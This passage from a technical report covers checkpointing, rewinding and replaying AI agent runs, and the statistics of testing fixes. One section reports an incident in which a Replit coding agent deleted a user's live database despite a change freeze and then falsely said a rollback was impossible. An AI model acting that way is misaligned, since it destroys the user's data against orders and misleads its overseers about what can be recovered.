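The saving in money is probably smaller, because the context grows during a run and later messages tend to cost more than early ones. If a message's cost rises in proportion to its position in the run, messages 70 to 90 account for 41% of the total cost, so rerunning only those messages saves 59%.

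A checkpoint helps much less when the fault comes early. If the fault is at message 10, five retries take 405 messages. The user also has to know roughly where the fault is, and current attribution software often misses by several steps, so it may be sensible to go back further than the suspected step. Five attempts from message 50 would take 205 messages, which is still less than half of what starting over each time would need.

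### LangGraph's threads and AgentSPEX's replay

LangGraph stores a run's checkpoints in a thread, a saved record with its own identifier. According to LangChain, LangGraph saves one checkpoint at each "super-step", a round in which all the scheduled nodes run, sometimes in parallel. A simple program with two nodes produces four checkpoints: an empty one, one with the user's input, and one after each node. Each checkpoint contains the program's stored values and the name of the node that runs next.

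A developer can replay a run from any of these checkpoints, or change some of the stored values first to create a branch. Both leave the original history intact. According to LangChain's guide, LangGraph skips the nodes before the checkpoint and runs all later ones again, including their calls to models and requests to other services, rather than playing back a recording. If a later node sends invitations, a replay sends them again.

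Checkpoints can be too far apart for teams of agents. If a developer builds a helper agent as a smaller program inside the main one, LangGraph by default treats all of the helper's work as a single super-step, so nobody can return to a point in the middle of it.

Khan also found that when a test program returned to a checkpoint where LangGraph had been waiting for a person's decision and supplied a different decision, LangGraph 1.2.9 saved the new one but never used it. All five versions tested had the same fault. A user who goes back to change an approval to a refusal would therefore need to check that the refusal took effect.

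AgentSPEX is a language for writing agent workflows as readable text files. Its software saves a checkpoint after each step, recording the finished steps, their outputs and the state of the isolated environment where the agents work (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *AgentSPEX*, 2026). After a crash or a network failure, the software can skip the finished steps and continue from the next one.

It can also load a chosen number of steps from an old trace and run only the rest live. Suppose a workflow for the pool task has one step that collects the prices and another that averages them. The user could rewrite the second instruction to say that all eight pools must count, load the first step from the trace and run only the second. The averaging step would receive the same table as before, so a new web search couldn't explain a different result. The table's mistakes would also remain, including the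 two-year-old prices.

### What coding agents can rewind

End users are most likely to encounter checkpoints in coding agents. Claude Code saves one before each user prompt. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can then restore the files, the conversation, or both from a menu. Restoring only the files lets the user keep a useful discussion while discarding the resulting edits, but the agent's context will still describe changes that no longer exist.

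The rewind function covers changes that Claude makes with its file-editing tools. It leaves out several others:

- Changes made by commands in the terminal, such as deleting or moving a file.
- Most edits by subagents, the helper agents that a session starts.
- Most changes that the user makes by hand or that another session makes at the same time.
- Files that are links to other files, which the software skips with a warning.

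For a multi-agent system, the most serious gap is that rewinding may not undo subagents' edits. If the main agent gives half the work to subagents, rewinding may undo only the main agent's half, and the project could end up in a state that never existed during the run. Anthropic recommends Git, the standard version-control program for code, for undoing subagents' edits and keeping a permanent history.

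Other products have similar gaps. As of its July 2025 documentation, Cursor tracked only the agent's changes, not manual edits. According to a reply in the 2026 forum thread *Restore Checkpoint not an option*, the restore button doesn't appear for agents that run in the cloud because their changes aren't on the user's computer. Kiro, a coding agent from Amazon, ignores files outside the working folder and deletes its checkpoints when the session ends.

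In Google's kit for building agents, a rewind restores one session's data but not data shared across a user's sessions or the whole application. The feature also doesn't manage outside services, according to Google's documentation.

A rewind can also undo too much. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) collected problems from 12 agent frameworks and tools, including a complaint that undoing one agent's work in Cursor also reverted the work of unrelated agents. When several agents are editing one project, it helps to check the list of changed files before and after a rewind.

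### Copying the whole environment

A more thorough approach is to run the agents in a sandbox, an environment separate from the rest of the computer, and copy everything in it. The copy includes files that terminal commands changed, which Claude Code's checkpoints miss.

Returning to a checkpoint has to restore the files and the running programs together. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) explain in *DeltaBox* that if a system restores only the files, a program that is still running may hold the contents of a file that no longer exists. If it restores only the program, the program may find files that have changed since it was saved. DeltaBox copies both between two actions and, on a reset, restores the files before letting the programs continue.

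Full copies are slow. In Dong and colleagues' tests, a widely used sandbox called E2B took about 1.07 seconds to save and 0.42 seconds to restore. A simpler method that copied the files back, restarted the agent and repeated its earlier actions took 14.2 seconds to restore. But on average, only 12.2% of the programs' memory and about 0.005% of the files change from one step to the next. DeltaBox saves only these changes, which takes about 11 milliseconds and happens while the agent is already waiting for the model. It usually restores a checkpoint in about 2 milliseconds.

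Fast saves and resets matter mainly because they make frequent saving practical and let software try many branches automatically, which is the main use that DeltaBox's tests cover. A person who resets a run a few times would hardly notice the difference between one second and 2 milliseconds.

DeltaBox restores only the sandbox. Planarian, the system by Guo and colleagues, also tries to reverse changes in outside services. It passes each of the agent's requests to a service through a program that works out how to undo it. For example, before the agent deletes rows from a database, the program saves them. On a reset, Planarian undoes the agent's requests in reverse order and then restores the sandbox. It blocks any request it can't find a way to undo.

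In tests on coding, system-administration and database tasks, Planarian added 1% to 3% to the completion time. The working version can undo changes only in databases, and every other kind of service would need new undo rules. It also assumes that nobody else is changing the data the agent uses, which may be true of a private test database but usually isn't true of a shared calendar.

The designs also differ in what the agents remember after a reset. Google's rewind keeps the abandoned requests in a log but leaves them out of the model's context. Planarian adds a note about the restored state and what happened in the previous attempt. *AgentRewind* (2026) also restores the environment while keeping a memory of earlier attempts. In *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026), the agent itself can ask for a reset when it isn't making progress, and it keeps a lesson about what went wrong.

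Planarian's best result came from an agent playing a Mario game. When the agent could return to earlier points with this kind of information, it scored 15 times as high as it did without checkpoints. The returns don't account for the whole gain, because saving checkpoints without ever returning to them also raised the score, perhaps by changing the game's timing.

Whether to tell the agents about the failed attempt after a reset depends on the user's purpose. If the user just wants the task done, the agents should know what failed. If the user is testing whether one edit fixes the fault, a note about the last attempt is a second change that could explain a better result.

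### Actions that a reset cannot undo

Some actions can't be undone even with a perfect copy of the environment. Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for exact restoration: the software must have a full record of the earlier state, the user must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A public post fails the last condition as soon as someone reads it, even if the user deletes it a minute later.

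Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools that agents can use into five classes. They put 333 in the safest class, which covers tools that only read information, and 115 of the other 203 in the least reversible class. They drafted these ratings with AI assistance. When one of them reviewed 148 of the ratings, again with AI suggestions, he or she agreed with the draft on 75 and rated 67 tools as less reversible. The real share of tools with permanent effects may therefore be higher, but the review wasn't independent.

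Restoring an old copy can also destroy other people's work. In one set of tests, an agent edited a text file and another writer then changed it. Restoring the whole saved file removed both edits. A program that compared the versions could keep the other writer's changes if the two had edited separate paragraphs, but it left the conflict unresolved if their edits overlapped.

When exact restoration isn't possible, the agents can sometimes take a **compensating step**, such as canceling a booking for a fee. According to *POLAR* (2026), recent systems adapted this method from a 1987 design for long database operations. SagaLLM prepares a compensating step for every action when it sets up the workflow, while STRATUS has a separate undo agent with a list of everything the others have done. The steps usually have to run in reverse order. If an agent booked a room and then added a dinner to the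 booking, it should cancel the dinner first, because it may not be able to find the dinner once the room is canceled.

**Delayed sending** avoids the problem by holding an action back until the user or the software has checked the work. Atomix, one of the systems covered in *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (2026), does this with actions that affect the outside world. The method suits emails and posts that nothing else depends on, but not a booking whose confirmation number the agents need for the next step, because the number doesn't exist until the booking goes through.

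In a **practice environment**, the agents work on a copy or a simulation. Some database services can create a branch of a database, so an agent can delete every record in the branch without affecting the real ones. For other tools, a language model can simulate the service, as in the test system ToolEmu. With a simulated shop, a user can see that an agent would order four croissants instead of one, but the simulation is less useful for checking the real shop's stock.

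If none of these methods works, the remaining protection is for the system to ask the user for approval before acting and to state plainly that a reset won't undo the action.

A reset can cause an irreversible action to happen twice. Many payment services recognize a repeated request by its reference number and ignore it. But after a reset, an agent writes the request again and may give it a new number, in which case the bank treats it as a new payment. Zheng and colleagues tested this with a simulated bank, and a duplicate payment went through in all 10 runs with a reset and in none of the 10 without one. They propose keeping a log of irreversible actions that resets don't erase. If the agent repeated a logged payment, the software would return the old receipt instead of paying again. They haven't yet built or tested this.

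### The Replit database

In July 2025, an AI agent on the coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, even though he had ordered a freeze on all changes. Fortune (2025) reported that the database held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback wouldn't work. Fortune reported that Lemkin recovered the data manually. In a post that the AI Incident Database reproduces, Lemkin wrote that Replit had called a rollback impossible and that "the rollback did work". The two accounts agree that the data was recovered but differ on how.

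The agent's answer also conflicted with a description of the rollback feature, quoted by The Stack, that included database changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the platform had backups and a one-click restore, according to NDTV.

An agent's statement about what can be recovered is model output, like the claim about the large latte, and may have no connection to the backup system. Lemkin told Fortune that he would have challenged the statement had he known this. A user in the same position should check the product's restore screen or contact its support team before accepting that the data is gone. It also makes sense to stop the agent first, since further repair attempts could overwrite something useful, and to copy the current data before restoring an old version.

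Replit responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollback system and working on a planning-only mode for the agent. The separation, which is a practice environment in the sense above, probably offers the best protection of the three because it doesn't depend on the agent obeying an instruction or on anyone noticing the damage in time. Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks* now describes checkpoints that include project files, the conversation with the agent and connected databases.

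### How often to save, and for how long

More frequent checkpoints let the user return closer to the fault. AGDebugger saves one before every message, and AgentSPEX saves one after every step. Claude Code's one checkpoint per prompt is enough for someone who sends a new request every few minutes. But if the 90-message run had come from a single prompt, the only checkpoint would be at the beginning, and five retries would still take 450 messages. A checkpoint before every tenth message would let the user return to message 61, so five retries would take 150 messages, with nine checkpoints instead of 90.

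Software can also choose more carefully when to save a checkpoint. DeltaBox skips the copy after read-only actions because it can repeat them. A checkpoint just before an approval prompt or a handoff would also be useful, since people often want to return to those points.

LangGraph lets developers save checkpoints throughout a run or only when the run ends, pauses for a person or stops with an error. The second option is faster, but if the computer crashes partway through, there will be no checkpoint from that run to return to.

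The storage that checkpoints need depends mostly on whether the software saves full copies or only changes. Suppose the programs in a sandbox use 1 GB of memory and the software saves a checkpoint before each of 90 messages. Full copies would take 90 GB. If 12.2% of the memory changes each time, as in the DeltaBox tests, one full copy and 89 sets of changes would take about 12 GB. The conversation needs far less space, so a product could reasonably keep it for much longer than the saved memory.

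Products differ in how long they keep checkpoints. Claude Code keeps file copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one, though users can change this period. Kiro keeps checkpoints only until the session ends. E2B keeps snapshots until someone deletes them, according to *Safe to Resume?* (2026). A user who finds an error after two months may therefore have nothing to restore in one product but a complete copy of the old environment in another.

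That complete copy is also a privacy risk, because a snapshot of memory can contain anything the programs had loaded, including passwords and private documents. Deleting a file from the current version doesn't remove it from older checkpoints, and rewinding may not delete anything either. If a user pastes a bank statement into the wrong conversation and then rewinds an agent built with Google's kit, the statement stays in the log, although the model no longer receives it.

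Returning to an old checkpoint can also restore permissions. Zheng and colleagues describe an agent that has a manager's approval to delete one customer's data. If the agent is reset to the moment of approval after deleting the data, it has the approval again and no record of having used it. The service that carries out the deletion should keep its own record of used approvals, because resetting the agent doesn't affect that record.

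For most tasks, it would be reasonable to keep every checkpoint until the user has checked the result, then delete all but the first and last. Work with medical or financial records may call for deleting those two as well, even though the user then can't go back if an error turns up later.

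## Testing whether a correction worked

Resetting a run lets the user change one message, keep everything before it the same, and see whether the result changes. If the team reports the 10:10 p.m. train after the user tells the Web Surfer to read the Sunday column, the new instruction may be the reason, but the Web Surfer might have read the right column on a second try without the edit.

To tell these explanations apart, the user can also continue the run from the same checkpoint without the edit and compare the results. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) calls redoing a step unchanged the "null intervention", and *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) calls it a placebo, as in a drug trial. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that a claim about what caused a failure needs this kind of evidence, because a transcript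 alone can't separate a cause from something that merely happened alongside it.

### How often an unedited run recovers

Programmers can turn down a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. But Shah explains that the output of hosted models varies even at zero, because servers process requests in batches and the size of a batch affects how the computer rounds numbers. Small differences can then grow. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) analyzed 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that attempts at the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their text, then followed different strategies. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), researchers ran some setups repeatedly, and 42% of those finished the task in some runs but not in others.

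Canale and Soulis measured how often failed runs recover by themselves. Their agents did office work for a simulated online shop, such as refunding customers for late deliveries. For each of 62 failed runs, 13 language models each chose one step and wrote a replacement for the agent's action there. The software then continued the run five times with the replacement and five times with the original action.

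When the software replayed the original action at a randomly chosen step, the agents succeeded 27.7% of the time. The researchers had picked runs that seldom recovered when replayed from the first irreversible action, where the average success rate was only 3.5%. The chance of a lucky recovery therefore seems to depend on where the replay starts, so a user should start the edited and unedited runs from the same checkpoint.

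In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation. Seven models rewrote the email, and all five continuations succeeded, compared with one in five for the original. Another model changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. None of its five continuations succeeded, but three of the five continuations without the edit did. The new refund amount probably made things worse, but without the unedited runs for comparison, it would only have seemed not to help.

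The comparison also protects against flaws in the checkpoint. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored saved states in a test where tools sometimes failed at random. Copies of the same state always behaved alike, but they differed from the original run in 9 of 24 states at a low failure rate and 20 of 24 at a higher one. They differed because the checkpoints had left out the position in the random number sequence. Edited and unedited runs from one checkpoint share such a flaw, so the user can still compare them with each other, though perhaps not with the original run.

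### What people did with AGDebugger

Epperson and colleagues watched people do this experiment in a two-part study of AGDebugger, the tool that resets a team of agents to an earlier message. All 14 participants were research scientists or graduate students at Microsoft who had experience with language models. They debugged the failed runs about the 1977 Yankees and the presidents' birthplaces.

In the first part, six people looked for errors in both runs. They had 15 minutes for each run, and used AGDebugger for one and a version that couldn't reset messages or show an overview for the other. With AGDebugger, they read for about 10 minutes before they tried an edit. Five of the six preferred the full tool, mainly because they could edit and reset messages, but in these short sessions they described the errors equally well with both versions.

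In the second part, eight other people received a summary of the errors the first group had found and had 30 minutes to steer one run to the right answer. Only two succeeded.

Participants still found the tool helpful, rating resetting and editing messages 4.9 out of 5 and both the overview and the ability to send new messages 4.1. Several said that seeing how the agents responded to a change helped them understand the failure. Nobody changed an agent's system prompt or model, apparently because they worried about breaking an agent they didn't fully understand. An end user would probably be at least as cautious, and would also lack the correct answer and the list of errors.

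### Three kinds of edit on the Yankees question

The eight participants made 24 edits, which Epperson and colleagues sorted into three groups. In the Yankees run, the Orchestrator had instructed the Web Surfer to find the player with the most walks and report his at-bats.

| Edit | Number | Example from the Yankees run | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the instruction more specific | 14 | Sort the batting table by walks, then report the at-bats in the first row | Was the instruction too vague? |
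| Simplify the instruction | 5 | Only find the player with the most walks | Was it too much to do at once? |
| Change the plan | 5 | Look for a Python library with old baseball statistics | Was the approach wrong? |

The first edit can show whether the vague instruction or the Web Surfer's reading of the table was at fault. The second edit tests finding Roy White separately from finding his 519 at-bats. If the agents name Reggie Jackson, they have failed before looking up any at-bats. The third edit avoids the web page, so if it worked, the user would get an answer but wouldn't learn why the agents had trouble with the table.

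The groups overlap. The researchers list the request to sort the table as a more specific instruction, but they call a similar edit by one of the successful participants a simplification.

### Why early edits did better

Both successful participants edited messages early in the run. One told the agents to use code instead of searching the web, and the other told them to sort a table before reading it. Epperson and colleagues suggest that late edits have less effect because the model's context already contains many messages that support the old approach. One participant resorted to capital letters to stop an agent from summarizing a whole page.

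Another explanation is that an early edit makes the agents redo more of the work. Shah points out that redoing even an irrelevant early step can change the result, because the agents also repeat every later decision, including the one that went wrong. Shah therefore looks for the latest step at which a fresh attempt still clearly changes the outcome. In the train run, redoing the misspelled search could lead to the right answer because the Web Surfer would also read the timetable again. If redoing the timetable step helps too, but redoing the arrival-time calculation doesn't, the timetable step is the likely source of the error.

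The two successes are less likely to be luck than they would be on most tasks, because the researchers chose questions that the team of agents consistently got wrong. But two people are too few to establish that early edits work better, and the researchers acknowledge that one good outcome doesn't show whether an edit is reliable.

Some sensible edits failed because the agents couldn't carry them out as written. One edit told the Web Surfer to visit three websites and then report back, but the Web Surfer could do only one thing per instruction. Before giving up on an idea, a user should check that the agents carried out the edit. In this example, the user could split the edit into three instructions and try again.

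### How DoVer tests suspected causes

*DoVer*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, automates the cycle of suspecting a step, editing it and running the team again. Its software adapts AGDebugger so that a language model can do the work of the human user:

1. The model divides the log into attempts, starting a new one wherever the team made a new plan.
2. For each attempt, it names a suspected agent and step and gives a reason.
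3. It turns the suspicion into an edit, either to the plan or to one of the Orchestrator's instructions.
4. The software restores the checkpoint before that step, applies the edit and lets the agents continue. It does this three times.

A suspicion counts as confirmed if at least two of the three runs succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents follow the edit in at least two runs but make little or no progress. Most of the remaining cases are inconclusive, often because the agents didn't follow the edit.

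| Tasks | Edits tested | Successful runs | Confirmed | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench (web research) | 72 | 17.6% | 15.3% | 13.9% | 66.7% |
| GAIA, all levels | 99 | 17.6% | 16.2% | 21.2% | 57.6% |
| GAIA, more Level 1 questions | 63 | 27.5% | 34.9% | 23.8% | 28.6% |
| GSMPlus (math problems) | 198 | 49.0% | – | – | – |

In a confirmed case, the Web Surfer had scrolled aimlessly through a NASA picture archive. With an edited instruction to search only the relevant week, the agent team found the answer. In a refuted case, the model's hypothesis was that the Web Surfer hadn't found a data file. The edit was an instruction to open the file, which the Web Surfer had already opened, and the runs still failed. In an inconclusive case, the edit was an instruction to jump to the end of an article, but the Web Surfer had no action for doing so.

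*DoVer* also found that different edits can independently repair the same failure. In Canale and Soulis's email example, rewriting the email fixed all five continuations. An edit nine steps earlier, which made the agent look up an order, fixed three of five, compared with none without the edit. A successful edit therefore shows that the run could still be rescued at that step, which isn't necessarily where it first went wrong.

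The success figures need some caution. The model that wrote the edits could see the correct answer, although its instructions told it not to give the answer away. End users usually don't have the correct answer. The experiment also had no unedited runs from the same checkpoints, so some successes could be due to chance. Two other methods, which criticized the result at the end of the run, repaired none of the 26 failed GAIA cases, but they didn't let the agents retry the suspected step.

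In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) come closer to the missing comparison. They collected 536 failed runs from three systems, including Magentic-One. The most successful of three methods that restarted the whole task repaired 6.9% of the failures within three attempts. A single edit at a suspicious step repaired 20.15%, which is strong evidence that targeted edits do more than give the agents another chance. All the agents ran on one model at temperature zero, so lucky recoveries may be more common in other setups.

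### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose that unedited runs from a checkpoint succeed 30% of the time. (The rates in this example are invented.) A useless edit would also succeed 30% of the time, so one success after an edit is weak evidence. Three successes out of three are more convincing, because a useless edit would achieve them with probability

$$0.3^3 = 0.027,$$

or 2.7% of the time. The table compares a useless edit with one that doubles the success rate to 60%:

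| Successes in three runs | Useless edit (30%) | Helpful edit (60%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34.3% | 6.4% |
| 1 | 44.1% | 28.8% |
| 2 | 18.9% | 43.2% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 21.6% |

*DoVer*'s standard for a successful edit is at least two successes in three runs. If unedited runs succeed 30% of the time, a useless edit would meet that standard almost 22% of the time. If they succeed only 5% of the time, it would do so less than 1% of the time. The user therefore has to measure the success rate of unedited runs to judge how strong the evidence for an edit is.

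To distinguish 30% from 60% reliably, the user needs many more runs. A standard formula for the number of runs of each version is

$$n = \frac{\left(1.96\sqrt{2\bar p(1-\bar p)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}\right)^2}{(p_2-p_1)^2},$$

where $p_1 = 0.3$, $p_2 = 0.6$ and $\bar p = 0.45$ is their average. The 1.96 limits the chance of seeing a difference where none exists to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The result is about 42 runs with the edit and 42 without. Even if every run starts from a checkpoint just before message 70 of 90, the whole comparison takes 1,764 messages.

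Large improvements are much easier to detect. By the same formula, which is rough for small numbers, an edit that raises the success rate from 10% to 90% needs only about five runs of each version. Small improvements need far more runs. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) compared retries on 1,068 questions that a model had answered wrongly. A plain retry fixed 15.1% of them, and a retry guided by a diagnosis fixed 18.5%. That difference is too small for a user to detect in a handful of runs.

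Trying several edits creates another problem. If a user tests five useless edits once each, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83.$$

If one of five edits succeeds and the user ignores the other four, a lucky result can look like a real fix. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against choosing the best run after seeing the results. The user can check the successful edit by running it again and counting only the new results. *VERSE* (2026) similarly accepts a repair only if a second replay also succeeds.

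### What three runs can tell a user

Few users will run anything 84 times. With three edited runs, the sensible conclusion depends on the result:

- Three successes are a good reason to keep the edit, provided that unedited runs usually fail.
- One or two successes leave the question open, although two make the edit somewhat more promising.
- Three failures are a good reason to try something else, if the agents followed the edit. An edit with a 60% success rate would fail all three times only 6.4% of the time.

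If the user can do six runs, three should leave out the edit. Suppose all three edited runs succeed and all three unedited ones fail. If the edit made no difference, there would be 20 equally likely ways for the three successes to fall among the six runs, so the chance of this result would be 1 in 20. That is decent evidence for choosing what to try next, but not enough to claim that the fault is fixed for good.

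The user also has to recognize a success. Three runs could all report an 11:40 train and still be wrong, if the Web Surfer read the Saturday column each time. Checking the edited step is often easier than checking the final answer. The user could pause each run as soon as the Web Surfer reports a time and compare that time with the timetable. This takes fewer messages than finishing each run, and later mistakes about the fare can't confuse the result.

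A user who only wants to catch the train can stop after one run if they have verified the departure time and the fare. They don't need to know whether the edit or chance produced the right answer. The statistics matter when the user wants to know what caused the failure or plans to reuse the correction.

### Repairing one run and preventing the next failure

An edited message affects only one branch of one run. When the user asks about another train next week, the Orchestrator will write a new instruction, which may be as vague as the original. To last, a fix has to be saved where the agents will use it again.

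If the product allows it, the user can save the corrected plan. In the train example, the plan could have one step that identifies the day of travel, another that reads the matching column, and a third that looks up the fare. Users of AgentSPEX, the workflow language by Wang and colleagues, can share such plans and compare versions to see what changed. A saved plan suits tasks that recur in nearly the same form, but it won't help with a different kind of task, such as a question about baseball.

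A standing instruction covers more tasks than a one-time edit. The user could turn the Yankees edit into "When a question asks for the highest or lowest value, sort the table by that column first." But a broad instruction can cause new failures, for example by making the Web Surfer waste time on tables it can't sort. The user should test it on the task that failed and on a few that already worked.

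Some faults need a change to the software. After studying the inconclusive cases, the *DoVer* researchers gave the Web Surfer a way to jump to the bottom of a page and improved its handling of PDFs. Edits to the Orchestrator's messages could then solve three cases that edits alone hadn't settled. An end user can't add such a tool, but a report to the developer that includes the failed step and the edit the agent couldn't follow would be more useful than "it gave the wrong answer".

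A saved test shows whether the fix still works later. It consists of a request, the correct answer and a rule for judging the result. The Yankees question makes a good test because the 1977 figures won't change. Train timetables change, so the user would have to keep a copy of the page or update the expected time. A good set of timetable tests would include trips on a Saturday, a Sunday and a weekday, since an instruction that always selects the Sunday column would pass if the only test were a Sunday trip.

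These tests should start from the beginning. A branch keeps the earlier messages fixed, which helps find the fault, but it can't show whether the agents will reach the right page in a new run. It also makes sense to repeat each test, for example five times, and to decide in advance how many successes count as a pass. If the original fault appeared in 30% of runs, a single test would miss it 70% of the time, and five tests would miss it about 17% of the time.
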